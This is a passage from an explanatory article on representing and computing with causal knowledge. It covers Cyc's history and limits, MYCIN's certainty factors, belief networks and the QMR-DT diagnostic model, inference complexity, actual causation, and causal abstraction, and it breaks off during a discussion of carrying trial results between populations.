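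In the newer scheme, most statements are true by default, and other statements can rank one as less likely than another. To answer a question, Cyc collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. If it has a rule that birds fly and learns that Pingu is a bird, it concludes that Pingu flies. If it also has a rule that penguins don't fly and learns that Pingu is a penguin, it has an argument on each side. It then concludes that Pingu doesn't fly if another statement ranks the bird rule as less likely than the penguin rule.

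This works well for exceptions, and Cyc can still use numbers where real statistics exist. In the barometer example, however, a ranking can express only that a storm is more likely after a low reading than on an average day, not how much more likely. Without further rules, it also can't show whether three weak arguments outweigh a strong one.

### How Cyc represents causes

Lenat's team wrote several microtheories of causation rather than looking for a single theory. Each had its own treatment, and together they were meant to cover the common cases. The team did the same for time and space. Causal knowledge in Cyc therefore takes several forms. CycL can relate one event to another as its cause, state the preconditions of an action ("you have to be awake to eat"), or express an effect as an ordinary if-then rule. As with causal triples, most of these statements don't give a full mechanism,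 and the absence of a statement doesn't mean it is false.

An early mistake by Cyc shows how much predicting an effect can depend on facts that nobody thought to enter. Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and the program applied this to the statue. Nobody had entered the rule that a statue has to keep more or less its original shape.

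It is not known how much of Cyc is causal. Lenat gave no figure in 1995, and twenty years later Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to hand-written knowledge, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents. Outsiders could not even tell how much of it concerned common sense and how much concerned special applications such as medical records. Only one of the five sample statements at the start of Lenat's article, the one about peanut butter and tables, describes what an action does. Five examples are too few to estimate a proportion, but they show that causes were one of many subjects the team had to cover.

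### How much knowledge would be enough

Lenat expected hand entry to be temporary. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would understand ordinary text, learn by reading, and finally do experiments of its own. He called this priming the pump. His estimates of the amount of knowledge or work required changed a great deal:

| Year | Lenat's estimate | What Cyc contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 150 person-years to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles | almost nothing |
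| 1986 | at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | |
| 1991 | 10 million facts, by 1994 or 1995, before Cyc could learn readily by reading | |
| 1995 | a million axioms as a "critical mass", with learning about to begin | about 1 million axioms |
| 2001 | 100 million statements, by 2007, to match a typical person | 1.5 million |
| 2015 | 95% of the way to learning by itself | 15 million |

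The rows are not strictly comparable, because the milestones differ and the team changed what it counted. But the target rose from hundreds of thousands of statements to a hundred million, and the learning was nearly always predicted to be a few years away. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and turned to selling it. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, published in April 2025 as an obituary for the project, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

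These figures also allow a rough test of the pump, the idea that each addition would make the next one easier. By 1995 the team had entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and Liu's totals give an average of 15,000 over the whole project. If the effect had been strong, the rate would have risen steeply. Liu did find that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. But he thought the later assertions might have been easier to write, since putting a client's existing business rules into logic takes less thought than working out the difference between a fruit and a vegetable.

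### Project Halo

It is easier to measure how much of a school subject has been encoded than how much of common sense, which has no syllabus. Project Halo, funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, aimed to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and teach students. In its six-month pilot, teams from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and the California research institute SRI International each encoded the same 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course for American high-school students.

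The organisers then set an exam with questions the teams had not seen. The programs could not read English, so people first translated the questions into formal language. Chemists marked both the answers and the explanations, which the programs had to produce in readable English. All three systems did about as well as the median student, roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. Cycorp's system started with by far the most general knowledge but did not score highest.

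According to the project's 2004 report, encoding cost about $10,000 a page, so a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million. Chemistry is also an easy subject to encode, because it has a fixed vocabulary and its textbooks already state the rules, many of them as equations. Chemists had spent a century organising the knowledge that the teams formalised.

### Why Cyc never learned by itself

Liu concludes that Cyc failed and never produced evidence of general intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called it AI's most notorious failure, and Davis wrote in 2016 that even specialists in knowledge representation mostly agreed. He added that anyone asked what interesting things had been done with Cyc would be largely at a loss.

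Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that lets doctors search in ordinary language for patients who meet certain conditions and explains why it selected them. Another system, for financial firms, flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. Liu replies that such work amounts to conventional expert systems and data integration, which larger companies also sell.

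Lenat and Marcus answered the wider criticism in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They argued that a trustworthy system should be able to show each step behind a conclusion, trace the steps to their sources, weigh arguments on both sides, and keep track of context. Cyc was built to do this, whereas language models do it unreliably. They proposed combining the two, with language models turning text into logic and Cyc checking the reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of explicit knowledge, but it doesn't support the original forecast, since they acknowledged that people still checked every new axiom by hand.

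One explanation for the failure, usually Lenat's own, is that Cyc still had too little knowledge. The best evidence for this comes from the medical project. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. The general knowledge was evidently of some use. But the explanation is hard to test when the required amount of knowledge keeps growing, and Cyc passed several of Lenat's thresholds without starting to learn.

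Liu leans toward another explanation, that logic was the wrong form for most of this knowledge. In 1994 the team reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*, but in 2006 a system for adding facts from text still got only about half of its sentences right. Liu thinks much of what people express in sentences doesn't translate into a formal language. He points to ABBYY, a software company that spent over $80 million on machine translation through a universal formal language and found that it could not compete with Google's statistical methods.

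Lenat had also argued that statistics could never settle whom "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models trained on text now resolve such pronouns routinely, so understanding language does not require hand-written common sense, as he had believed it did. A hand-written model may still be useful for other purposes, such as checking an answer.

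Closed development is a third possible reason. Cycorp never released the full system. OpenCyc, a small public part of it, appeared in 2001 and ended in 2017, and a larger version for researchers shut down in 2019. Cycorp never entered Cyc in public benchmarks, and academics who tried the system found it difficult to use. Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting Cyc's contents, building on them or measuring what they could do. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Cycorp's own staff had the full system for decades and could not get it to learn.

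*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which followed a 2025 workshop of more than 50 specialists, calls for a shared public store of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. An engineer could install a module on, say, household objects as easily as a software library, and each statement would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Modules could use different formal languages, including probabilistic causal models. The proposal's main objection to existing public collections is that they consist largely of triples, which can't easily express that a drug increases a gene's activity in one context and reduces it in another.

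Chaudhri and colleagues want contributors to agree on common infrastructure and conventions instead of debating the ideal representation. That would avoid Cyc's isolation and the need to fit everything into one language. But they admit that there is no easy way to translate knowledge from one formal language to another, so two modules about the same household might not work together. They also have no established method for making knowledge entry less laborious. Much of the best earlier work depended on a few exceptionally gifted people, and Chaudhri and colleagues describe the use of language models to write foundational knowledge as under-explored.

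## Combining causes and computing answers: from rules to causal networks

Cyc's builders dropped numerical certainty because people were inventing the numbers. A medical program can't easily do the same, because a doctor facing several possible diseases needs to know how likely each one is. The designers of MYCIN, which identified bacterial infections and recommended drugs, therefore gave each if-then rule a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. If two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them into x + y − xy, so two rules with factors of 0.6 combine to 0.84.

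Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argued that programmers mostly could not add uncertain rules as freely as certain ones, though this scheme seemed to let them. The program still runs after someone adds an uncertain rule, but the right strength for that rule depends on what other evidence the program has. Certain rules don't have this problem, because evidence that proves a conclusion still proves it whatever other evidence comes in.

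A year later Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gave an example with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one black bean and one white, jar 2 holds two white beans, and jar 3 holds two black. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the chance that it came from jar 1 is still one third, so the rule "if black, then jar 1" should have strength 0. But if the first bean is white and the second is black, the jar must be jar 1, so the same rule should have strength 1.

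### Two diseases and one fever

Medicine has the same difficulty whenever two diseases can cause the same finding. Suppose that diseases A and B each affect 10% of patients, independently of each other, and that each has a 0.9 chance of causing a fever. Nothing else causes fever in this example. Each disease then gives a patient a fever with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both fail to do so with probability 0.91 × 0.91:

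P(fever) = 1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.172

A patient with disease A has no fever only if A fails to cause one (0.1) and B doesn't cause one either (0.91):

P(A and fever) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.91) ≈ 0.091

P(A | fever) ≈ 0.091 / 0.172 ≈ 0.53

Now a test confirms that the patient has B. Someone with both diseases has a fever with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and someone with B alone has one with probability 0.9:

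P(A | fever, B) = (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

| What the doctor knows | Probability of disease A |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 |
| the patient has B | 0.10 |
| the patient has a fever | 0.53 |
| the patient has a fever and B | 0.11 |
| the patient has a fever and not B | 1.00 |

Researchers call the drop from 0.53 to 0.11 *explaining away*. Disease B accounts for the fever, so the fever is very weak evidence for A. A rule "if fever, then A" with one fixed strength can raise belief in A from 0.10 to 0.53, but it can't also give 0.11 for some patients and 1 for others. Adding a rule that B counts against A doesn't help, because B has no bearing on A unless the patient has a fever.

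A programmer can get around this by writing a separate rule for each combination of evidence. Heckerman and Horvitz did so for a story in which a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Their rules give the phone call a strength of 0.8 as evidence of burglary if there was no radio report and 0.1 if there was. But if the radio signal is poor and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

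Their alternative was the causal network, which they called a belief network. Its arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to the phone call, and from the earthquake to the announcement. The alarm's table gives the probability that it rings for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake. Nobody has to write down that an earthquake weakens the case for burglary, because that follows from the tables by the ordinary rules of probability.

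Causal networks also make it easier to add knowledge. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is April 1st and that he played a prank on his neighbour last year. The network needs a new variable with its own probability, an arrow from it to the phone call, and a new table for the phone call. All the other tables stay the same, whereas the rule-based version needs twice as many rules. Someone still has to check which other variables the new one affects, so the parts of a network are less independent of each other than rules that hold with certainty. Heckerman and Horvitz also acknowledged that a causal network needs more probabilities and more computation than a simple set of rules.

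### Noisy-OR and a model of internal medicine

Holmes's alarm has two causes, but a symptom can have dozens. A yes/no finding with k possible causes needs a table of 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With ten causes that is 1,024 numbers, and most of them are for patients with several of the diseases at once, whom few doctors have ever seen.

The *noisy-OR* rule replaces the table with k numbers, one for each cause. Each number is the probability that the cause produces the finding when it is the only one present. When several causes are present, each has its own independent chance of producing the finding, so the finding is absent only if they all fail:

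P(finding absent) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … for the causes that are present

The fever example used this rule when it combined two probabilities of 0.9 into 0.99. For two causes, the probability of the finding is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which is also MYCIN's formula for combining two rules. Noisy-OR applies the formula from causes to effect, which is correct as long as the causes act separately, whereas MYCIN applied it from evidence to conclusion, which gives wrong answers whenever one cause explains away another.

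Shwe, Middleton and colleagues at Stanford tried this on a large scale. They started from the knowledge base of two diagnostic programs built at the University of Pittsburgh, INTERNIST-1 and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Both programs scored diseases with hand-made formulas, and their knowledge base had taken more than 20 person-years to build. The Stanford group turned the INTERNIST-1 version into a causal network named QMR-DT, described in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991). The network has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, each running from a disease to a finding, so a finding has about ten possible causes on average.

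Noisy-OR made the conversion possible. The network needs about 45,000 probabilities: one for each disease, one for each arrow, and one *leak* probability for each finding, which covers causes other than the diseases in the model. Some findings have as many as 150 possible causes, and a full table for one such finding would need about 10⁴⁵ probabilities.

Most of the 45,000 numbers were rough. QMR's developers had rated how often each disease produces each finding on a scale from 1 to 5. The Stanford team asked one of them, Randolph Miller, what range of probabilities he associated with each rating, and used the midpoints, so the 40,740 arrows have only five different strengths, from 0.025 to 0.985. The probabilities of the diseases came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, but only about 60% of the disease names in QMR and the hospital records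 matched closely.

Mistakes in such numbers can be hard to notice. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and all were women. The program therefore gave men a zero probability of having it, which no amount of evidence can raise. The team found the error only when a test case had that diagnosis.

### What QMR-DT leaves out

Shwe and colleagues listed the assumptions they knew to be wrong:

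- Diseases never cause one another. A severely narrowed aortic valve greatly increases the risk of heart failure, but in the model the two are unrelated.
- Diseases and findings are either present or absent. In reality cirrhosis can be mild or severe. Slow blood clotting suggests a severe case, which makes other signs of liver damage more likely, and a yes/no variable loses that information.
- Findings have no shared steps between them and the disease. An overactive parathyroid gland raises the calcium in the blood, which can cause both muscle weakness and constipation. A patient with one is therefore more likely to have the other, but not in the model.
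- Diseases act separately on each finding. This is reasonable for diverticulitis and colon cancer, which cause bleeding in different ways. It is less accurate for an overactive parathyroid and the cancer myeloma, which both cause muscle weakness by raising calcium.
- Every finding is an effect of disease. The model has an arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking.

The backwards arrow from heart attack to smoking does limited harm in diagnosis, since a history of smoking still counts as evidence of a heart attack. It does much more harm when the model is used to predict the effects of interventions. Setting the smoking variable from outside cuts the arrow into it, as with the barometer's needle, so the model implies that not smoking can't reduce anyone's risk of a heart attack. Although most of its arrows are causal, QMR-DT is a diagnostic model and would be unsafe for advice on prevention.

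### How accurate it was

Middleton, Shwe and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, the second part of the same study, compared how QMR-DT and QMR ranked the possible diagnoses in 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. Each patient had one disease. QMR-DT estimated its probabilities by sampling 40,000 random patients per case and weighting each by how well that patient's diseases accounted for the findings. The team also tried a much simpler calculation on the same network, which assumes that the patient has exactly one disease.

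| Method | Right disease first | In the top five | In the top 20 | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 22 | 5 to 20 seconds |
| QMR-DT, sampling | 12 | 18 | 20 | 94 minutes on average |
| QMR-DT, assuming one disease | 13 | 20 | 23 | 3 seconds on average |

QMR ran on a different computer, so its time is only roughly comparable. The differences in ranking between QMR and sampling were not statistically significant, nor were those between the two QMR-DT methods. With 23 cases, only a large difference would have been significant. The assumption that each patient has one disease suited these patients, but it would fail for the many hospital patients who have several. QMR's developers meant doctors to use it interactively, which the test did not allow.

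The results suggest that a causal network built from an existing knowledge base can match the original program, but they don't show that it diagnoses better. Middleton and colleagues also found that giving every disease the same prior probability made no significant difference. Giving every finding the same tiny leak probability made the rankings significantly worse, and the right disease reached the top five in only 14 cases instead of 18. On these cases, estimating how often a finding has some cause outside the model mattered more than knowing how common each disease is.

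### Quickscore

QMR-DT relied on sampling because applying Bayes' rule directly would mean considering all 2⁵³⁴ combinations of its 534 diseases. Shwe and colleagues calculated that this would take a computer performing 100 billion multiplications a second more than 10¹⁴⁴ years.

Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* describes a much faster exact method called quickscore, which relies on absent findings being easy to compute with. If a patient has no fever, each disease is either absent or present and failing to cause one. The calculation can therefore take the diseases one at a time and multiply the results. In the two-disease example, each disease contributes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the probability of no fever is 0.91², or 0.8281. With 534 diseases there are 534 such factors instead of 2⁵³⁴ combinations. More absent findings add only a little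 work to each factor.

A finding that is present is harder, because at least one disease must have caused it and the diseases are no longer separate. Quickscore rewrites presence in terms of absence. For two findings, it uses

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

If A and B each also cause a rash with probability 0.9, then the probability of a fever and a rash together is 1 − 0.8281 − 0.8281 + 0.8118 ≈ 0.156. Each term on the right is easy to compute, but the number of terms doubles with each added finding, so three findings need eight terms and four need sixteen.

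On a Macintosh II, quickscore typically took less than a minute for nine present findings. Of the 400 cases in a library that QMR's developers used for testing, it finished a quarter within 15 minutes each. Each additional present finding doubles the running time. The teaching cases in Middleton and colleagues' test averaged 18 present findings, and a case with 18 would take about eight hours. A case can have as many as 50, which would take about four million years, or about four years on a computer a million times faster.

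Quickscore also loses precision because it adds and subtracts large terms to reach an answer that may be tiny. The Macintosh kept about 19 decimal digits, and with more than about 15 findings present, the answer was usually so small that rounding errors swamped it.

In 1994, D'Ambrosio's *Symbolic Probabilistic Inference in large BN2O networks* got further by using the missing links between diseases and findings in the graph. His program first deals with the finding that has the most possible causes. Sometimes the remaining findings then fall into groups that share no diseases, which the program can process separately. In one case, ten findings split into groups of five, four and one. With a limit of 20 minutes, the program finished eight of ten teaching cases but only one of ten difficult cases from hospital conferences. D'Ambrosio noticed that the findings with the most causes, which take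 the most computing time, are usually also the least useful for diagnosis, since almost any disease can produce them.

Quickscore depends on QMR-DT's simplifications. Heckerman saw ways to add degrees of severity, diseases that cause one another and intermediate steps such as raised calcium to the model, but no straightforward way to extend quickscore to handle them. The team would therefore have lost its fast exact method by making the model more medically accurate.

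### Why no method is fast on every network

Gregory Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT team, proved that computing exact probabilities in causal networks is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as scheduling a large timetable. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One can see why by turning an exam timetabling puzzle into a network. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, does much the same with puzzles in general. Each exam becomes a variable whose value is a random time slot. Each pair of exams with a student in common gets a variable that is true if the two slots differ. Further variables combine these into one that is true only if the slots differ for every such pair. This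 last variable has a probability above zero exactly when a workable timetable exists, so anyone who can compute that probability can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a probability given some evidence is also NP-hard in general, even if the estimate may be off by almost 0.5.

These results concern the worst networks, and many real ones are easy. For the standard methods, the difficulty depends on a network's treewidth. To answer a question, a program eliminates the variables it doesn't need one at a time, and for each one it builds a table covering that variable and every variable that interacts with it. Two causes of the same effect count as interacting, since one can explain away the other. The treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest table when the elimination order is the best possible. If all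 variables are yes/no, the largest table has 2,048 entries at a treewidth of 10 and about two trillion at a treewidth of 40.

The total number of variables matters much less than how they are connected. MUNIN, a model of nerve and muscle disorders, has more than 1,000 variables but few enough connections for exact methods to work. In QMR-DT, a single finding with 150 possible causes makes all 150 diseases interact with one another, so the treewidth is at least 150. Quickscore avoids the huge table this would otherwise require only because QMR-DT uses noisy-OR.

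Kwisthout and colleagues proved that low treewidth is also necessary for fast inference by any method that has to work on arbitrary networks, provided the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. The hypothesis is unproved and stronger than the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, so it could be false without affecting Cooper's result. Kwisthout and colleagues also pointed out that some classes of networks with high treewidth may have other structure that makes them easy.

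### Sampling and known mechanisms

Sampling is the usual way around high treewidth, and it is often accurate enough, because a doctor needs only the likely diseases in roughly the right order. On the 23 teaching cases, two separate runs of the QMR-DT sampler gave very similar probabilities for the leading diseases. On many of the harder conference cases, the two runs disagreed. These patients have many findings and often several diseases, so few randomly sampled patients resemble them and the estimate depends on a handful of samples. The team later reported that an improved sampler gave repeatable answers on these cases too. Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate the answer directly, using cases simulated from the model. This moves most of the computation to training, but the network may be unreliable on cases unlike those it was trained on.

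Knowing more about the mechanisms also makes answers easier to compute. A program can translate a causal network into a *circuit*, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that answers each question in one pass. Darwiche (2022) notes in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* that circuits have handled networks with treewidths in the hundreds by using regularities in the networks' tables, such as an effect that follows from its causes with certainty. The same circuit can answer questions about observations and interventions.

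Older circuit methods needed the actual numbers in the tables. Darwiche describes a newer method that requires only knowing which variables are completely determined by their causes, even if the rules are unknown. Normally, a program must keep a variable in its tables until it has processed everything that involves that variable. If the variable is determined by its causes, the program can copy the variable's mechanism into two parts of the calculation and eliminate the variable from each part separately. This works because the same causes always give the variable the same value in both parts.

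Darwiche shows how large the saving can be with a family of graphs in which one hidden cause affects n variables, another affects n more, and each pair of variables, one from each group, jointly causes another variable. With n = 30, the graph has 962 variables and a treewidth of 31. If the variables are yes/no, standard methods need tables with about four billion entries, while the new method needs tables with only eight.

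This doesn't make every network easy to compute with. The timetable network is still as hard as solving the timetable itself, even though only the exam slots are random and fixed rules determine every other variable. But engineers who know how each part of a machine works can often compute with graphs that would be too hard to use if the effects depended on chance.

### What counterfactuals cost

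Counterfactuals seem to need more computation than other questions, because the program has to consider both what happened and what would have happened. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) illustrates the calculation with a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, using one gate for the sum and another for the carry. When only the first input is on, both outputs are off, although the sum should be on. The counterfactual question is whether the circuit would have given the right answer if both inputs had been on.

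To answer this, the program builds a *twin network* with two copies of the circuit, one for the real situation and one for the imagined one. The copies share the variables that record whether each gate is working. The observed outputs show that the sum gate is probably faulty, and that information carries over to the imagined copy, where the program switches both inputs on.

Han and colleagues proved that if the original network has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1, so the size of the largest table is at most squared. For example, a network with treewidth 10 has a largest table of 2,048 entries, and its twin's largest table has at most about four million. On random networks of 50 to 300 variables, the increase was often much smaller than the limit. A program that can quickly answer questions about observations and interventions can therefore answer counterfactual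 ones in reasonable time too.

The proof covers models whose equations are all known. As the two storm rules showed, several sets of equations can fit the same data equally well but give different counterfactual answers. In practice, the main obstacle to answering counterfactuals is usually finding the equations, and computing with them adds comparatively little difficulty.

### Deciding what caused an event

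Finding what actually caused an event can be hard even when every equation and every fact about the case is known. A counterfactual question already includes the change to consider, but finding an actual cause requires searching for the right change.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the obvious test for a cause, which is whether the bottle would have stayed intact if she hadn't thrown. Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

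*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) sets out a definition by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that handles such cases. The definition allows other variables to be held fixed while testing a possible cause. If Billy is held to not throwing, the bottle breaks when Suzy throws and survives when she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. A further condition keeps the definition from counting too many things as causes. In the test of Billy's throw, Suzy doesn't throw, and the bottle must still break when he throws, even after restoring what actually happened between his throw and the bottle. His rock never actually hit the bottle, and with that fact restored the bottle survives, so his throw is not a cause.

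Testing one arrangement of this kind is quick, but there are many to test, since a program may leave each of the other variables alone or hold it at any of its values. With 30 other yes/no variables, there are 3³⁰ arrangements, or about 200 trillion. For models with only yes/no variables, deciding whether something is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition is NP-complete, and so as hard as the timetable problem. It is probably harder for variables with more values.

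The original definition also had some odd results. Suppose A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, while C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The definition counts A's loading B's gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. Halpern and Pearl changed the definition to exclude this result. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that the change makes the general problem harder, unless some widely believed assumptions about computation are false.

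Simple graphs are again much easier. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz) proved that under the original definition a program can quickly decide whether one variable's value caused another's if the relevant part of the graph is a tree and each variable has a limited number of direct causes and possible values. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studied the diagrams that safety engineers use to work out how component failures make a whole system fail. These diagrams contain only AND gates, which fail if every input fails, and OR gates, which fail if any input does. Even so, finding actual causes is fast under only one of the three main versions of the definition and NP-complete under the other two.

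The answer also depends on which variables the model contains. If the model of the bottle includes who threw but not whose rock hit, Suzy and Billy are in identical positions, so both throws count as causes. Caltais and colleagues found a similar dependence in fault trees. Under some versions of the definition, two trees that fail in exactly the same circumstances can give different causes for the same failure because they include different intermediate events.

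## Choosing variables so that separate causal models can be joined

The choice of variables also affects whether two causal models can be joined. Nobody can model all of medicine at once, so nutritionists might model how diet affects cholesterol, cardiologists might model how cholesterol affects the heart, and somebody could then connect the two graphs at cholesterol, the variable they share. This works only if the shared variable means the same thing in both models, at a compatible level of detail, and if an effect measured in one population holds in the other. The joined graph may also contain a loop that neither original had.

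### Total cholesterol

Doctors once thought that the total amount of cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. When researchers tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered the total, higher cholesterol increased the risk in some experiments and reduced it in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute these conflicting results to the choice of variable, because total cholesterol combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which protects against it.

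Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that each unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. There are many ways to raise total cholesterol by 10 units:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +5 |

A causal model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease must assign one effect to a rise of 10 in total cholesterol. No single value is correct, because do(total cholesterol = x) does not specify a definite intervention.

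Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a similar hypothetical case. LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. Their figures imply a risk of about 0.48 in the whole population, so setting everyone's total to medium could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it. A randomised trial would not reveal this ambiguity, because it would measure only the effect of the drug the researchers used, and the data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines think a truthful answer is either the whole range of possible effects or "can't tell".

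A variable can be ambiguous for one effect and good for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 whenever the total is medium. The example also includes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. The effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how someone achieves that total. Cardiologists could therefore use total cholesterol for years without trouble, and the problem would appear only when someone joined their model to a model of the other disease. This makes total cholesterol harder to recognize as a bad variable than Fodor's "fridgeon", which was obviously one.

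### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL solves this problem, but always choosing the finer description is impractical. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, and engineers work successfully with just its temperature and pressure. Researchers call the relation between a detailed causal model and a valid summary of it *causal abstraction*.

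Rubenstein and colleagues gave a precise condition for it. The modeller needs one rule that turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one, for example by adding up two quantities, and another that turns each fine intervention into a coarse one. There are then two ways to predict what a fine intervention does to the coarse variables:

- Carry out the intervention in the fine model, then summarise the result.
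- Translate the intervention, then carry it out in the coarse model.

The coarse model is valid if intervening in the fine model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. This must hold for every intervention the modeller allows. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine intervention, and if one fine intervention can be made by adding to another, the same must be true of their translations.

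Total cholesterol fails this test. Raising LDL by 10 and raising HDL by 10 both translate to raising total cholesterol by 10, so the coarse model predicts the same effect for both, but the fine model predicts different effects.

Averages can be suitable variables for joining causal models under a strict condition. Suppose four farms use fertiliser that pollutes two rivers, and every tonne adds 3 units of pollution in total, however it divides between the rivers. Raising average fertiliser use by one tonne then means using four more tonnes, which add 12 units of pollution and raise the average across the two rivers by 6. If a tonne from one of the farms adds 5 units instead of 3, average use no longer determines average pollution.

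Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the condition is too loose. If the modeller allows no interventions and considers only one set of background conditions, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other. Their stricter definition requires that the translation of interventions follow from the rule for summarising states, that every coarse state correspond to some fine state, and that the two models agree whatever the probabilities of the background conditions.

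Suppose an election has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to two advertisements in the same way. A model that records only each group's vote count and the winner is a good summary because it correctly predicts what the advertisements do. It can't represent someone changing a single voter's vote, because the group's count also depends on the other 32 people.

In another example, the fine model has an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone doesn't restrict the energies, since a suitable speed and height can still produce any values, so under the stricter definition it translates into no intervention on the coarse model. But for an object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, changing the mass from 1 kilogram to 2 doubles both energies. The coarse model is valid only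 if the modeller rules out interventions on mass alone and allows, for example, those that set all three fine variables together.

A summary is therefore valid only for a particular set of interventions, and joining two models can introduce interventions outside that set. QMR-DT's yes/no variable for cirrhosis was good enough for ranking diagnoses, but it couldn't represent the effect of a drug that turns severe cirrhosis into mild cirrhosis.

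The theory is still changing. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, an abstraction that covers every coarse intervention always divides the fine variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that don't have this form.

### Carrying a result from Los Angeles to New York

Two models may have the same variables but describe different places. In Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), *External Validity*, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where they can observe people but not experiment on them. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, the researchers only have to reweight the results:

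P(recovery in New York | do(treatment)) = sum over ages of P(recovery in Los Angeles | do(treatment), age) × P(age in New York)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment cures 80% of younger people and 40% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the cure rate there is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If 40% of people in New York are younger, the cure rate there is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56.

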